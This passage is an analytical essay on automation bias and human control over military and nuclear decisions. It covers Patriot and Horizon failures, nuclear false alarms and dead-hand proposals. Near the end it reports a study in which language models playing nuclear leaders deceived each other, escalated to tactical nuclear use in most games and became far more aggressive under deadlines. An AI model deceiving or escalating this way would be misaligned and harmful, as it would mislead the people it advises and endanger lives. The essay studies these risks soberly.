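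General attitudes to AI are more mixed. In the nine-country survey, 53% of people were interested in using AI in their daily lives and 46% thought it was, on balance, more accurate than humans, but 43% called it dangerous and 36% sinister. The West Point cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers. Members of the public who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by about 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed led by about seven points.

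Such opinions are a poor guide to what a particular person will do. When Kahn and colleagues compared individuals, people's beliefs about AI did not significantly predict whether they would follow its wrong advice. Maier's participants had a high opinion of their chatbots but gave no more money.

### Limits of the experiments

The participants had almost nothing at stake. The cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of a course, and misidentifying an aircraft harmed no one. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. A real officer might check more carefully, or he might check less because he is tired, frightened and glad to put some of the blame on a machine. Participants also know that researchers are watching them. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested that this could explain why the Israeli results differ so much from press reports of officers approving an AI system's targets within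 seconds. However, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong.

Most of the military experiments also measured only one of the two errors. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could detect people following wrong advice but not people failing to act because the machine gave no alert. A warning system that misses an attack, or a control program that doesn't report a rising temperature, causes the second kind of error. If officers are under standing orders to trust the system, their own scepticism may make little difference. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that such orders could cause harm even if the operator has no automation bias.

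A machine that is almost always right is the hardest kind to reproduce in an experiment. In the aircraft studies, the advice was wrong half of the time, which no army would tolerate in a real system. If a system erred once in 10,000 decisions, a volunteer who reviewed 200 of them would have about a 2% chance of seeing a mistake, so researchers would need thousands of volunteers or months of each volunteer's time. The median session at West Point lasted 12 minutes, which is long enough to show how people treat an unfamiliar machine but not how they would treat it after five years without incident.

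## Cases in which people believed a faulty computer

Armed forces and businesses have relied for decades on machines that are almost always right, and inquiries have reconstructed some of the failures in detail. In most of these cases, somebody had the authority to stop the mistake. The sceptics' argument depends on whether that person really made a decision.

### Friendly aircraft over Iraq

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies threats and a crew member decides whether to fire. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

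On March 23 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew thought it was coming for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Friendly aircraft normally send a coded signal that identifies them, but a British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment for sending it had probably failed. The battery was also still waiting for its own communications equipment, so the crew had limited information about other aircraft in the area. They fired, killing both airmen. The inquiry found that the software's criteria for this kind of missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed, but a real missile could have killed them in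 that time.

On April 2 another battery's screens showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, describes what followed in *Army of None* (2018). An officer at headquarters told the battery to ready its launchers but didn't order it to fire. In Scharre's account, nobody approved the shot. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and it killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

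Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, blame much of this on how the Army organised the work. Its 2002 guidance made automatic mode the default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to think. Training relied on rote drills, and Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Crews became used to "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In some of the 2003 incidents, a person gave the approval that the rules required before the system attacked a wrongly identified aircraft.

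The Army had prepared its crews for heavy missile attacks, which never came. According to a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missiles during a month when coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights. If the software misidentified only one flight in 4,500 as a missile, the crews would have seen about as many false missiles as real ones. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to hesitate. The board rated Patriot's defence against real missiles a success, but it wanted operators to have more control.

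### The airliner that the computer tracked correctly

The US Navy's Aegis system can do much the same things as Patriot, but the Navy expects its sailors to identify aircraft themselves and warns them in training that parts of the system may fail. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The shootdown is a poor example of blind trust in a computer, though people often cite it as one.

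The recorded data showed that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian code, but the crew told their captain that a military aircraft was descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received an intelligence warning of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had also hit another US ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. One officer aboard suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and the crew of a nearby US frigate saw it climbing, but the captain still fired.

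The system's design may have contributed to the crew's error. The ship's large displays didn't show altitude, so a sailor had to read the figures from a smaller screen and compare them over time to see whether an aircraft was climbing. But if the crew had relied more on their computer, the passengers would probably have lived. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of harm from bias against automation, so it is evidence about human error under stress and, if anything, supports delegation.

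A more recent case may be similar. During the 2026 war with Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Three US senators cited reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated map data in the strike, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and public information about the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. If the target list was already wrong, officers working without AI could have made the same mistake.

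### Lavender and the army's denial

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *"Lavender"* in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him about a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found the system was right about 90% of the time, and then approved its wide use about two weeks into the war.

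According to Abraham's sources, an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human" beyond his stamp of approval. The check would catch a woman wrongly marked as a militant, since the armed groups had no women fighters, but not a man who had the same name as a militant or had been given a militant's old phone. Officers might have found those errors in the underlying intelligence, but they didn't have to look at it.

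The army denies this account. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether somebody is one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Analysts could follow that rule and still take only 20 seconds per target, so the statement doesn't fully answer the officers. But the two sides contradict each other about what the software does, and the records that could show how long analysts took are secret. The six officers' accounts could also be accurate for their own units but not for the whole army.

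If the officers are right, their commanders had an estimate of the error rate and accepted it, so this wasn't quite a case of people believing a faulty computer. Training the reviewers to be more sceptical would not have changed much, because the army had chosen a procedure that gave them almost no time for doubt.

### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose a system makes 300 recommendations a day, 10% of them are wrong, and one person spends 20 seconds reviewing each. The reviews take 100 minutes a day. A reviewer who catches a third of the 30 wrong recommendations stops 10 and approves 20. The table shows the results at other rates, assuming the reviewer never rejects a correct recommendation.

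| Share of errors caught | Errors approved per day | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10.0% |
| One third | 20 | 6.9% |
| Two thirds | 10 | 3.6% |
| Nine tenths | 3 | 1.1% |

A reviewer who catches a third of the errors prevents ten mistakes a day, which may save ten lives. But he changes the result in only 10 of 300 cases, and the system decides the rest. By this crude measure, he has about 3% of the influence even though he has all of the formal authority.

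More time would probably help, but at ten minutes each, the same recommendations would take 50 hours to review, and the organisation would need seven people on eight-hour shifts. Even ten minutes may be little better than 20 seconds if the reviewers can see only the system's own summary.

A reviewer's influence can also fall while safety improves. If engineers cut the system's error rate to 1%, it makes three mistakes in 300 cases a day. A reviewer who still catches a third of them stops one and passes two. The results are ten times safer than before, but the reviewer now changes only one decision in 300. A low rate of overruling is therefore not evidence of a bad system, but it does mean that anyone counting on the reviewer to catch a new kind of failure is relying on someone who almost never changes a decision.

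### The Chinese ship

The clearest recent case involves a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026), which cites unnamed sources, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

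*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes an episode that one source said "almost started a war". An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and the report went out. Armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

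The analyst had the best chance to object, because he or she had the intelligence that the chatbot was interpreting. It isn't clear whether the analyst checked the answer. Defense One (2026) mentions research in which users relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. Veteran intelligence officials quoted by Ynetnews said that AI puts analysts under more pressure to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts may be more inclined to trust it.

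The commanders, by contrast, "treated the report as though it were accurate", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. It looked like any other report, and they may not have known that a chatbot was involved. If so, they weren't showing automation bias, since they thought they were trusting a colleague. Even a commander who is properly wary of AI can't apply that wariness to a report that doesn't mention AI, so the familiar format removed the one clue that might have prompted somebody to ask for the evidence.

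In this case a human check worked. The officials who stopped the operation went back to the evidence, as the sceptics expect responsible people to do before a dangerous step. But they did it very late, and nobody has said publicly why they did it. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out that there is no information about which checks the report had gone through before it reached the people preparing the operation. An interception at sea takes hours to arrange, which gave the officials time that a missile warning would not.

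The evidence for the episode is thin. Every account relies on CNN's sources, and the Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific didn't respond to CNN. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Hindustan Times rightly adds "if true" before drawing any lesson. Gulf News reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked for investigations by inspectors general, who could confirm or correct the story.

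Human analysts can also make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the US government accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. AI may make such errors more frequent, because it lets one person turn a guess into a finished report in minutes. One of CNN's sources said the case involving AI was not isolated, according to Ynetnews, but nobody has published a count of such cases.

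### The Post Office and Horizon

One closer look was enough to reveal the mistake about the Chinese ship. In Britain, hundreds of people spent years telling the Post Office that its computer system was wrong, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them.

The Post Office, a state-owned company, began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. ICL, which became part of Fujitsu, had built it. Most of the branches belonged to subpostmasters, self-employed people who had often put their savings into a shop with a post office counter. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the till held less, the Post Office usually treated the shortfall as the subpostmaster's debt, and sometimes as theft.

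The first evidence against the computer came from the subpostmasters, who knew they hadn't taken the money. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about shortfalls that came to roughly £25,000. The Post Office sued him. He couldn't afford a lawyer, and in 2007 the High Court ruled against him and ordered him to pay about £321,000 for the Post Office's legal costs, and he went bankrupt. In 2010 a court sent Seema Misra, a pregnant subpostmaster, to prison for theft.

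The helpline told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having such problems. Each complaint therefore looked like one person's excuse, although together the complaints were strong evidence of a fault. Fujitsu had evidence too. It kept a log of known errors, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office long denied that they could.

Simple arithmetic might have made the Post Office suspect the software. Suppose (these figures are invented) that it has 14,000 branches, and that in a given year one subpostmaster in 1,000 steals and the software creates a false shortfall at one branch in 200. There would be 14 thefts and 70 false shortfalls, so only one shortfall in six would be due to theft. The Post Office instead accepted what Kahn and colleagues call "the unlikely case that hundreds of postmasters were involved in theft and fraud".

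In 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and Alan Bates, who had lost his branch after refusing to accept Horizon's figures, organised a campaign. In 2013 accountants the Post Office had hired reported faults in Horizon. A barrister also warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for the prosecution hadn't told the courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office continued to defend the system in public, and Bates and 554 others had to sue.

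They won in December 2019, when a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that the early version of Horizon had not been remotely reliable. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021. After a television drama about Bates caused a public outcry in January 2024, Parliament passed a law that cancelled most of the other convictions at once. Kahn and colleagues put the number of wrongful prosecutions at 736. The public inquiry's first report, published in July 2025, includes cases brought by other prosecutors and puts the number of people convicted at about 1,000. It also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

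Automation bias explains only part of this. The inquiry concluded that some senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make mistakes, while the company maintained the fiction that Horizon's data was always accurate. The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor, and it collected the money it was owed according to Horizon. An institution can go on trusting a computer because admitting that the computer is wrong would be expensive and embarrassing. Horizon was not an AI system or a sophisticated one, and its mistakes lasted because the people who could see them had no power to correct the record.

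### The presumption that a computer works

English law made it harder for the subpostmasters to defend themselves. Until April 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this rule was burdensome and served little purpose, because most computer errors are either obvious or caused by mistakes in the data typed in. Parliament repealed the rule in 1999. Once that took effect, the courts went back to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

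A defendant can produce evidence of a fault in theory, but the error logs belong to the company that owns or supplies the system. A subpostmaster who didn't know about a bug couldn't ask for its records, and without them the court would presume there was no bug. The presumption may do little harm with a wristwatch or a traffic light, which usually fails in ways that people can see. But a large accounting program can be right in thousands of branches and wrong in one, and the wrong total looks just like a correct one.

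Marshall, Christie and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, proposed a replacement in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021). A party that relies on a computer record would first have to disclose the system's known faults, its audits and how its owner manages changes to it. If these disclosures gave reason for doubt, the party would have to show that the faults hadn't affected the record.

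The Ministry of Justice took evidence on reform from January to April 2025. Reform is difficult partly because nearly all evidence now passes through a computer. If prosecutors had to prove the reliability of every text message and breath test, trials could become very slow, so the ministry wanted to separate records that a device merely captures from those that software generates. The presumption was still in force at the end of 2025. Because judges created it, only an act of Parliament or a ruling by a higher court can remove it.

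### Green's critique and the remedies

Governments often guard against faulty software by requiring a person to supervise it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some forbid software to make decisions alone, some state that officials may depart from its advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. As in the experiments, they miss the algorithm's mistakes and often overrule it wrongly.

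He also argues, more troublingly for the sceptics, that the policies can do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt software it shouldn't use. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who approved the output, even though that official had little power to prevent the error. In the example of the 300 recommendations, the reviewer would be blamed for 20 mistakes a day that somebody else's schedule made almost inevitable.

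Green would give institutions the work that these rules assign to individuals. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and give evidence that its proposed human check works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This fits welfare offices and courts better than armies, which won't publish how they choose targets. A legislative committee or an inspector general with access to secret records might be a partial substitute.

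An agency could get the evidence that Green asks for by planting errors. Airports already do something similar when they insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. If an agency slipped 60 false recommendations into a month's work and the reviewer caught 20, it could decide whether a catch rate of about a third was good enough. It would have to keep anyone from acting on the 40 the reviewer missed, a serious risk with weapons. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones, and the agency couldn't plant kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

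Other remedies follow from the individual cases. An intelligence report could state which findings came from an AI system and link each to its source, so that a commander knows what to check. Kahn and colleagues recommend minimum standards for what users must understand about a system, and regular reviews of the rules for using it. They are less confident in warnings alone. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and updated their software with more alerts to keep drivers attentive. But the following April, the US road-safety regulator opened a new investigation, partly into whether the update was adequate.

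These remedies take time or money, and they all depend on the organisation wanting to find its own mistakes. The Post Office paid accountants for an independent review and then ended their contract.

### Why famous failures mislead

The Patriot, Lavender and Horizon cases became famous because they went badly, or reportedly did. Cases in which a person correctly overruled a computer are almost never recorded. If a Patriot crew decides that a missile on the screen is really an aircraft and holds fire, the aircraft lands and there is no inquiry. Stanislav Petrov is a famous exception, and his story took years to become public.

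The number of disasters is therefore a poor measure of how often people catch mistakes. If reviewers in one army face 1,000 dangerous errors and catch 99% of them, while those in another face 20 and catch half, each army has ten disasters. The totals are the same even though the first army's reviewers are far better at catching errors.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because many computer mistakes that people approve are never discovered. The courts took about two decades to recognise the harm Horizon had caused, even though it happened in peacetime and living victims could organise and sue. An army that kills the wrong man because of a faulty recommendation may record him as a militant and count the error as a success. It's hard to say which bias is larger.

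These cases show that a trained crew can approve a fatal mistake and that an institution can side with a computer against hundreds of honest people. They can't show how often such things happen, and the argument about AI catastrophe depends partly on that. Better estimates would need records of near misses. Civil aviation has them, because pilots and controllers in the United States can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. But the public knows about the Chinese ship only because people talked to CNN. If officials had checked the report a day earlier, before any aircraft took off, the incident would probably have stayed out of the news.

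## Who decides on nuclear launch

Nuclear forces have had near misses too, and governments have released enough records for historians to reconstruct several of them. Each time, a computer or a radar crew reported an attack that wasn't happening, and somebody decided not to act on the report. Sceptics can fairly count these cases as successes for human control. But to rely on these cases, sceptics have to show that nuclear states still have people who can stop a mistaken launch, and will keep those people as warning times shrink and machines improve.

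### From sensor to release

In the United States, a launch in response to an attack would go through six steps:

| Step | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites pick up the heat of a rocket, and radars follow the missile later in its flight | Maintain the sensors |
| Assessment | Software works out the missile's path and likely target | Officers judge whether the warning is genuine |
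| Decision | Networks connect the president with military commanders | The president decides, and needs nobody's agreement |
| Order | Networks carry a coded message to the forces | Officers send the message and check that it is authentic |
| Release | Computers run the launch sequence | Crews turn keys |
| Flight | The missile steers itself | Nobody can call it back |

Machines already do almost all the work before assessment and after release. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the warning systems as semi-automated. Officers assessing a warning check whether heat-detecting satellites and radar agree. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket in the satellite data, but it won't show up on radar. But radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, which may take several minutes.

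The release step requires people by design. Two officers in an underground launch centre have to turn their keys together, and normally a second centre has to do the same. If an attack destroyed the launch centres, a crew in the air could take over. The Air Force and Navy rehearsed this in Montana in September 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (2026). Operators aboard a Navy aircraft sent test commands to a separate group of launch sites, covering every stage up to the signal that ignites the rocket. The Air Force runs such tests about twice a year. Keeping a crew in the air prepares for a surprise attack without making the response automatic.

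The Pentagon doesn't seem to be rushing to put AI into this chain. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They add that some work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, computers and links a state uses to direct its nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association, by contrast, describes three militaries racing to build AI into those systems. Both accounts could be accurate, since a project that is a low priority for the Pentagon can still move faster than its critics would like.

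Agahi expects that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. AI would then be used in the first two steps and affect what the president sees on screen, but it would not make the decision itself.

Adversaries' use of AI could also affect the launch decision. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands the US nuclear forces, warned in an August 2026 speech that adversaries might use AI to improve cyberattacks or choose targets faster, leaving less time to decide (Eurasia Review, *USSTRATCOM Commander*, 2026).

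### Five alarms that people rejected

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter jets took off, and so did the plane meant to carry the president in a nuclear war, though without the president. Officers checked the data directly from the satellites and radars, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system.

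On June 3, 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's officers reported that their own sensors showed no attack. The same thing happened three days later. Engineers traced both alarms to a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. The system constantly sent test messages in which the number of incoming missiles was zero, and the chip had been replacing some of the zeros with twos.

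One warning nearly reached President Carter. In his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996), Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, writes that an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 220 missiles, and then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to phone the president when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. Historians aren't sure whether this happened in 1979 or 1980.

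Stanislav Petrov's decision in September 1983 was harder. Sunlight on clouds had set off the Soviet satellites' missile alarm, so he couldn't dismiss it by checking their raw data. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very bad. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, but later said he had been only about half sure. He had no authority to launch anything and could only have passed on a warning for others to judge.

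In January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian government in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the operators. The rocket looked somewhat like a missile from an American submarine, and officers activated the briefcase that President Boris Yeltsin would have used to authorise a strike. After a few minutes they could see that the rocket wasn't heading for Russia.

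These five cases are weaker evidence for human control than they look. If people handled all five alarms correctly and the cases were independent, a failure rate as high as 45% would still be just about consistent with the record, since it would give about a 5% chance of five correct decisions (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The two alarms in June 1980 weren't independent, which weakens the evidence further. There is also a selection effect, because a wrong decision in one of these cases might have left few historians to record it.

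It's also unclear how much the people did that a machine couldn't have done. In 1979 and 1980 the officers compared the display with the sensors, and a fairly simple program could do that. In 1995 the Russians waited to see where the rocket went. Petrov's doubts would be harder to program, because they depended partly on how he thought a country would start a nuclear war.

### What an alarm proves

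The chance that an alarm is genuine depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm went off. Let *a* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the warning system detects an attack if there is one, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. Bayes' rule then gives

P(attack | alarm) = *d·a* / (*d·a* + *f*·(1 − *a*)).

Suppose the chance of an attack is one in a million per day, false alarms happen on one day in 100,000, and the system is nearly certain to detect a real attack. In a million days one would expect one attack and ten false alarms, so about 9% of alarms would be genuine. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to one in a thousand per day, about 99% of alarms from the same system would be genuine.

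The screens could look identical in both cases, because only *a* has changed and no missile sensor can measure *a*. It depends on what the other government wants, how frightened it is and what it thinks it could gain, so somebody has to judge *a* from political and military evidence.

A second sensor helps, but the result still depends on that judgement. Suppose a radar picks up 95% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. If it detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls from 9% to about 0.5% in peacetime, but only from 99% to about 83% in the crisis. A leader who was already convinced that war was coming could easily explain away the missing radar signal.

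A crisis may also make false alarms more common, because both sides move their forces, test their equipment and interfere with each other's computers. If false alarms became a hundred times as frequent, the 99% would fall back to 50%.

The real warning systems of the late 1970s were far worse than the one in the example. According to a Senate report of October 1980, officers held 147 conferences in 18 months, about two a week, to evaluate possible threats. Three false warnings in that period led the armed forces to prepare aircraft or send them up. At that rate, if the daily chance of attack was one in a million, only about one in 5,500 warnings this serious would have been genuine.

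AI could improve these odds by making false alarms rarer. If it cut them tenfold in the example, an alarm in peacetime would be genuine 50% of the time instead of 9%, and there would be fewer alarms overall. This is a good reason to use AI in early warning, provided it doesn't miss real attacks or make new kinds of mistake.

Besides judging how likely it is that an attack is real, a leader has to compare the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake with the extra harm of waiting during a real attack. If the mistake would be 20 times as bad, the leader should launch only when more than 95% sure the attack is real. If it would be 200 times as bad, the threshold is about 99.5%, and even the alarm in the crisis doesn't meet it. Waiting does much less harm to a country with missile submarines hidden at sea, because an attacker can't destroy them in the first strike.

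### RYAN, a computer that judged the danger of war

The Soviet Union tried to use a computer for part of this judgement. In 1981 its intelligence services began an operation called RYAN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers in Western capitals had to report possible signs of preparation for war, such as lights on at night in government ministries or a drive for more blood donations.

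The KGB also had a computer model that compared the two superpowers. According to a secret 1990 review by a US presidential advisory board, the model used about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data and expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. The Soviets regarded 40% as dangerously low, and by 1984 the figure had fallen to 45%.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later explained that his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, and that Moscow took the reports as confirmation of its fears. Its estimate of *a* could therefore rise without any new evidence. In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. Historians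 still disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

RYAN had no authority to launch anything, and it isn't clear how much weight Soviet leaders gave to the computer's figure. But RYAN shows how a computer could influence a nuclear decision without controlling the launch. According to Scharre and Depp, intelligence analysis is one of the areas where the Pentagon is concentrating its adoption of AI. A president's estimate of *a* would come largely from that analysis. The intelligence report on the Chinese ship reached commanders in this way.

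### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also built a dead hand, a system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation after the leadership had been killed. It was called Perimeter and entered service in 1985. According to *The Dead Hand* (2009) by David Hoffman, a journalist who interviewed people involved in the programme, the leadership could activate Perimeter during a crisis. It would then use seismic, light and radiation sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and check whether it still had contact with the military leadership. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, the authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles.

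Soviet planners also considered a version without people. According to Hoffman, they rejected it and left the last step to the officers in the bunker.

Perimeter is perhaps the best historical evidence that leaders will not let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, had a political system that discouraged public objections, and had already automated most of the steps, but they still wanted people to carry out the last one. This also suggests that autocrats don't always choose an obedient machine over an officer, even though they have a motive to do so.

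It is unclear how much real authority those officers had. They would have been underground during a crisis, cut off from their superiors, with a system indicating that nuclear weapons had exploded in their country. They might have had no other source of information, and they had orders for what to do next. Nobody knows whether they would have refused to follow those orders.

Perimeter may even have made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who is sure that somebody will retaliate after his death can wait when a warning is ambiguous. The system also responded to signs of explosions, such as shaking ground, rather than to warnings, so a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds could not have triggered it. But after the leaders had switched it on, an accident or an attack by somebody else could have met the same conditions.

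The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Outsiders cannot check whether people still have to take the last step in a launch.

### A proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct the country's nuclear forces, following responses decided in advance. They made the proposal in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an essay in the magazine War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. An enemy who expected to destroy the command system before the president could respond might be tempted to strike.

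In their view, this wouldn't take the decision away from people, because a president would have made it earlier. They repeated the proposal in 2024. Eisenhower's advance instructions to his commanders had a similar purpose, but a commander could judge whether the situation was the one Eisenhower had in mind. A program would have to recognise the situation from its data.

Most of the published reaction was hostile. Luke O'Brien's reply in the same magazine, *Whither Skynet?*, argued against reviving the idea. A few weeks after the essay appeared, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that nobody was keener than he was to bring AI into the military, but that he hesitated to use it in nuclear command and control.

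Several objections to letting AI launch nuclear weapons don't depend on how good AI becomes. American submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack, so a president doesn't have to launch within minutes to be able to retaliate. An enemy would have a strong reason to feed the system false data, and could set it off by accident. And if the system responded as planned, nobody could use the last few minutes to negotiate or limit the war.

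Supporters of the proposal can answer the first objection by arguing that submarines are useful for retaliation only if somebody can send them an order, and that an attack might destroy the communication links or kill everyone with the authority to send one. But people can solve this problem too. Each British prime minister writes a sealed letter to the commander of each missile submarine, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The United States has a line of succession and airborne command posts. None of these arrangements is certain to work, but an attacker would be reckless to count on all of them failing.

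If a machine launched nuclear weapons on every alarm, and a false alarm happened on one day in 100,000, the chance of an accidental launch over 30 years would be about 10%. With the US warning systems of 1979, such a machine would very probably have launched within a year. A machine that checked several independent sensors first would be much less likely to launch by accident, and one that waited for nuclear explosions would be less likely still. But the longer a machine waits, the less it helps with the problem that Lowther and McGiffin wanted to solve.

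No government has publicly adopted such a system. But two experts with experience of American nuclear policy openly proposed one, for reasons that weren't foolish, so it is too strong to claim that nobody would consider it. Still, the reaction to their proposal is stronger evidence for the sceptics' view than the proposal is against it.

### War games with language models

Singer was answering *AI Arms and Influence*, a study that Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026. Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

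In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller weapon meant for use against military forces. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way to its opponent, even when it was losing, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. The models also deceived each other. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down.

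GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline and usually lost them. When it had a deadline, it became much more aggressive and won most of its games. Anyone who had tested it only in games without a deadline would therefore have badly misjudged how it would act in a crisis with a deadline.

For a language model to start a nuclear war by its own decision, somebody would first have to put it in charge of the weapons, and it would then have to choose to attack. Payne's games are evidence about only the second step, so they can't be used to estimate how likely nuclear war is. If the chance of somebody putting a model in charge is one in 10,000, then even a model that always attacked would add a risk of only one in 10,000. Payne told New Scientist that he didn't think anybody was realistically giving machines control of nuclear silos.

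The games also had no human players, so they don't show whether people would have been more restrained. The models had nothing to lose, the scenarios put them under great pressure, and newer models may play differently. The results would matter most if a leader or a staff officer asked a model for advice, because these models never chose to give way and a deadline could greatly change their behaviour.

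### Promises to keep people in control

Most nuclear states have said that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Their promises cover different parts of the launch process, and outsiders cannot verify any of them.

The American commitment is the most detailed. The Pentagon promised in its Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 to keep a human in the loop, and the White House framework of 2024 made this a rule for federal agencies, covering both the steps that inform a president's decision and those that carry it out. In the defence law for fiscal year 2025, Congress also made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but it set no penalties. A stronger bill in 2023 would have banned spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it didn't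 pass. Members of Congress can question officials in secret about whether the armed forces are following the policy, while other countries have to rely on the government's assurances.

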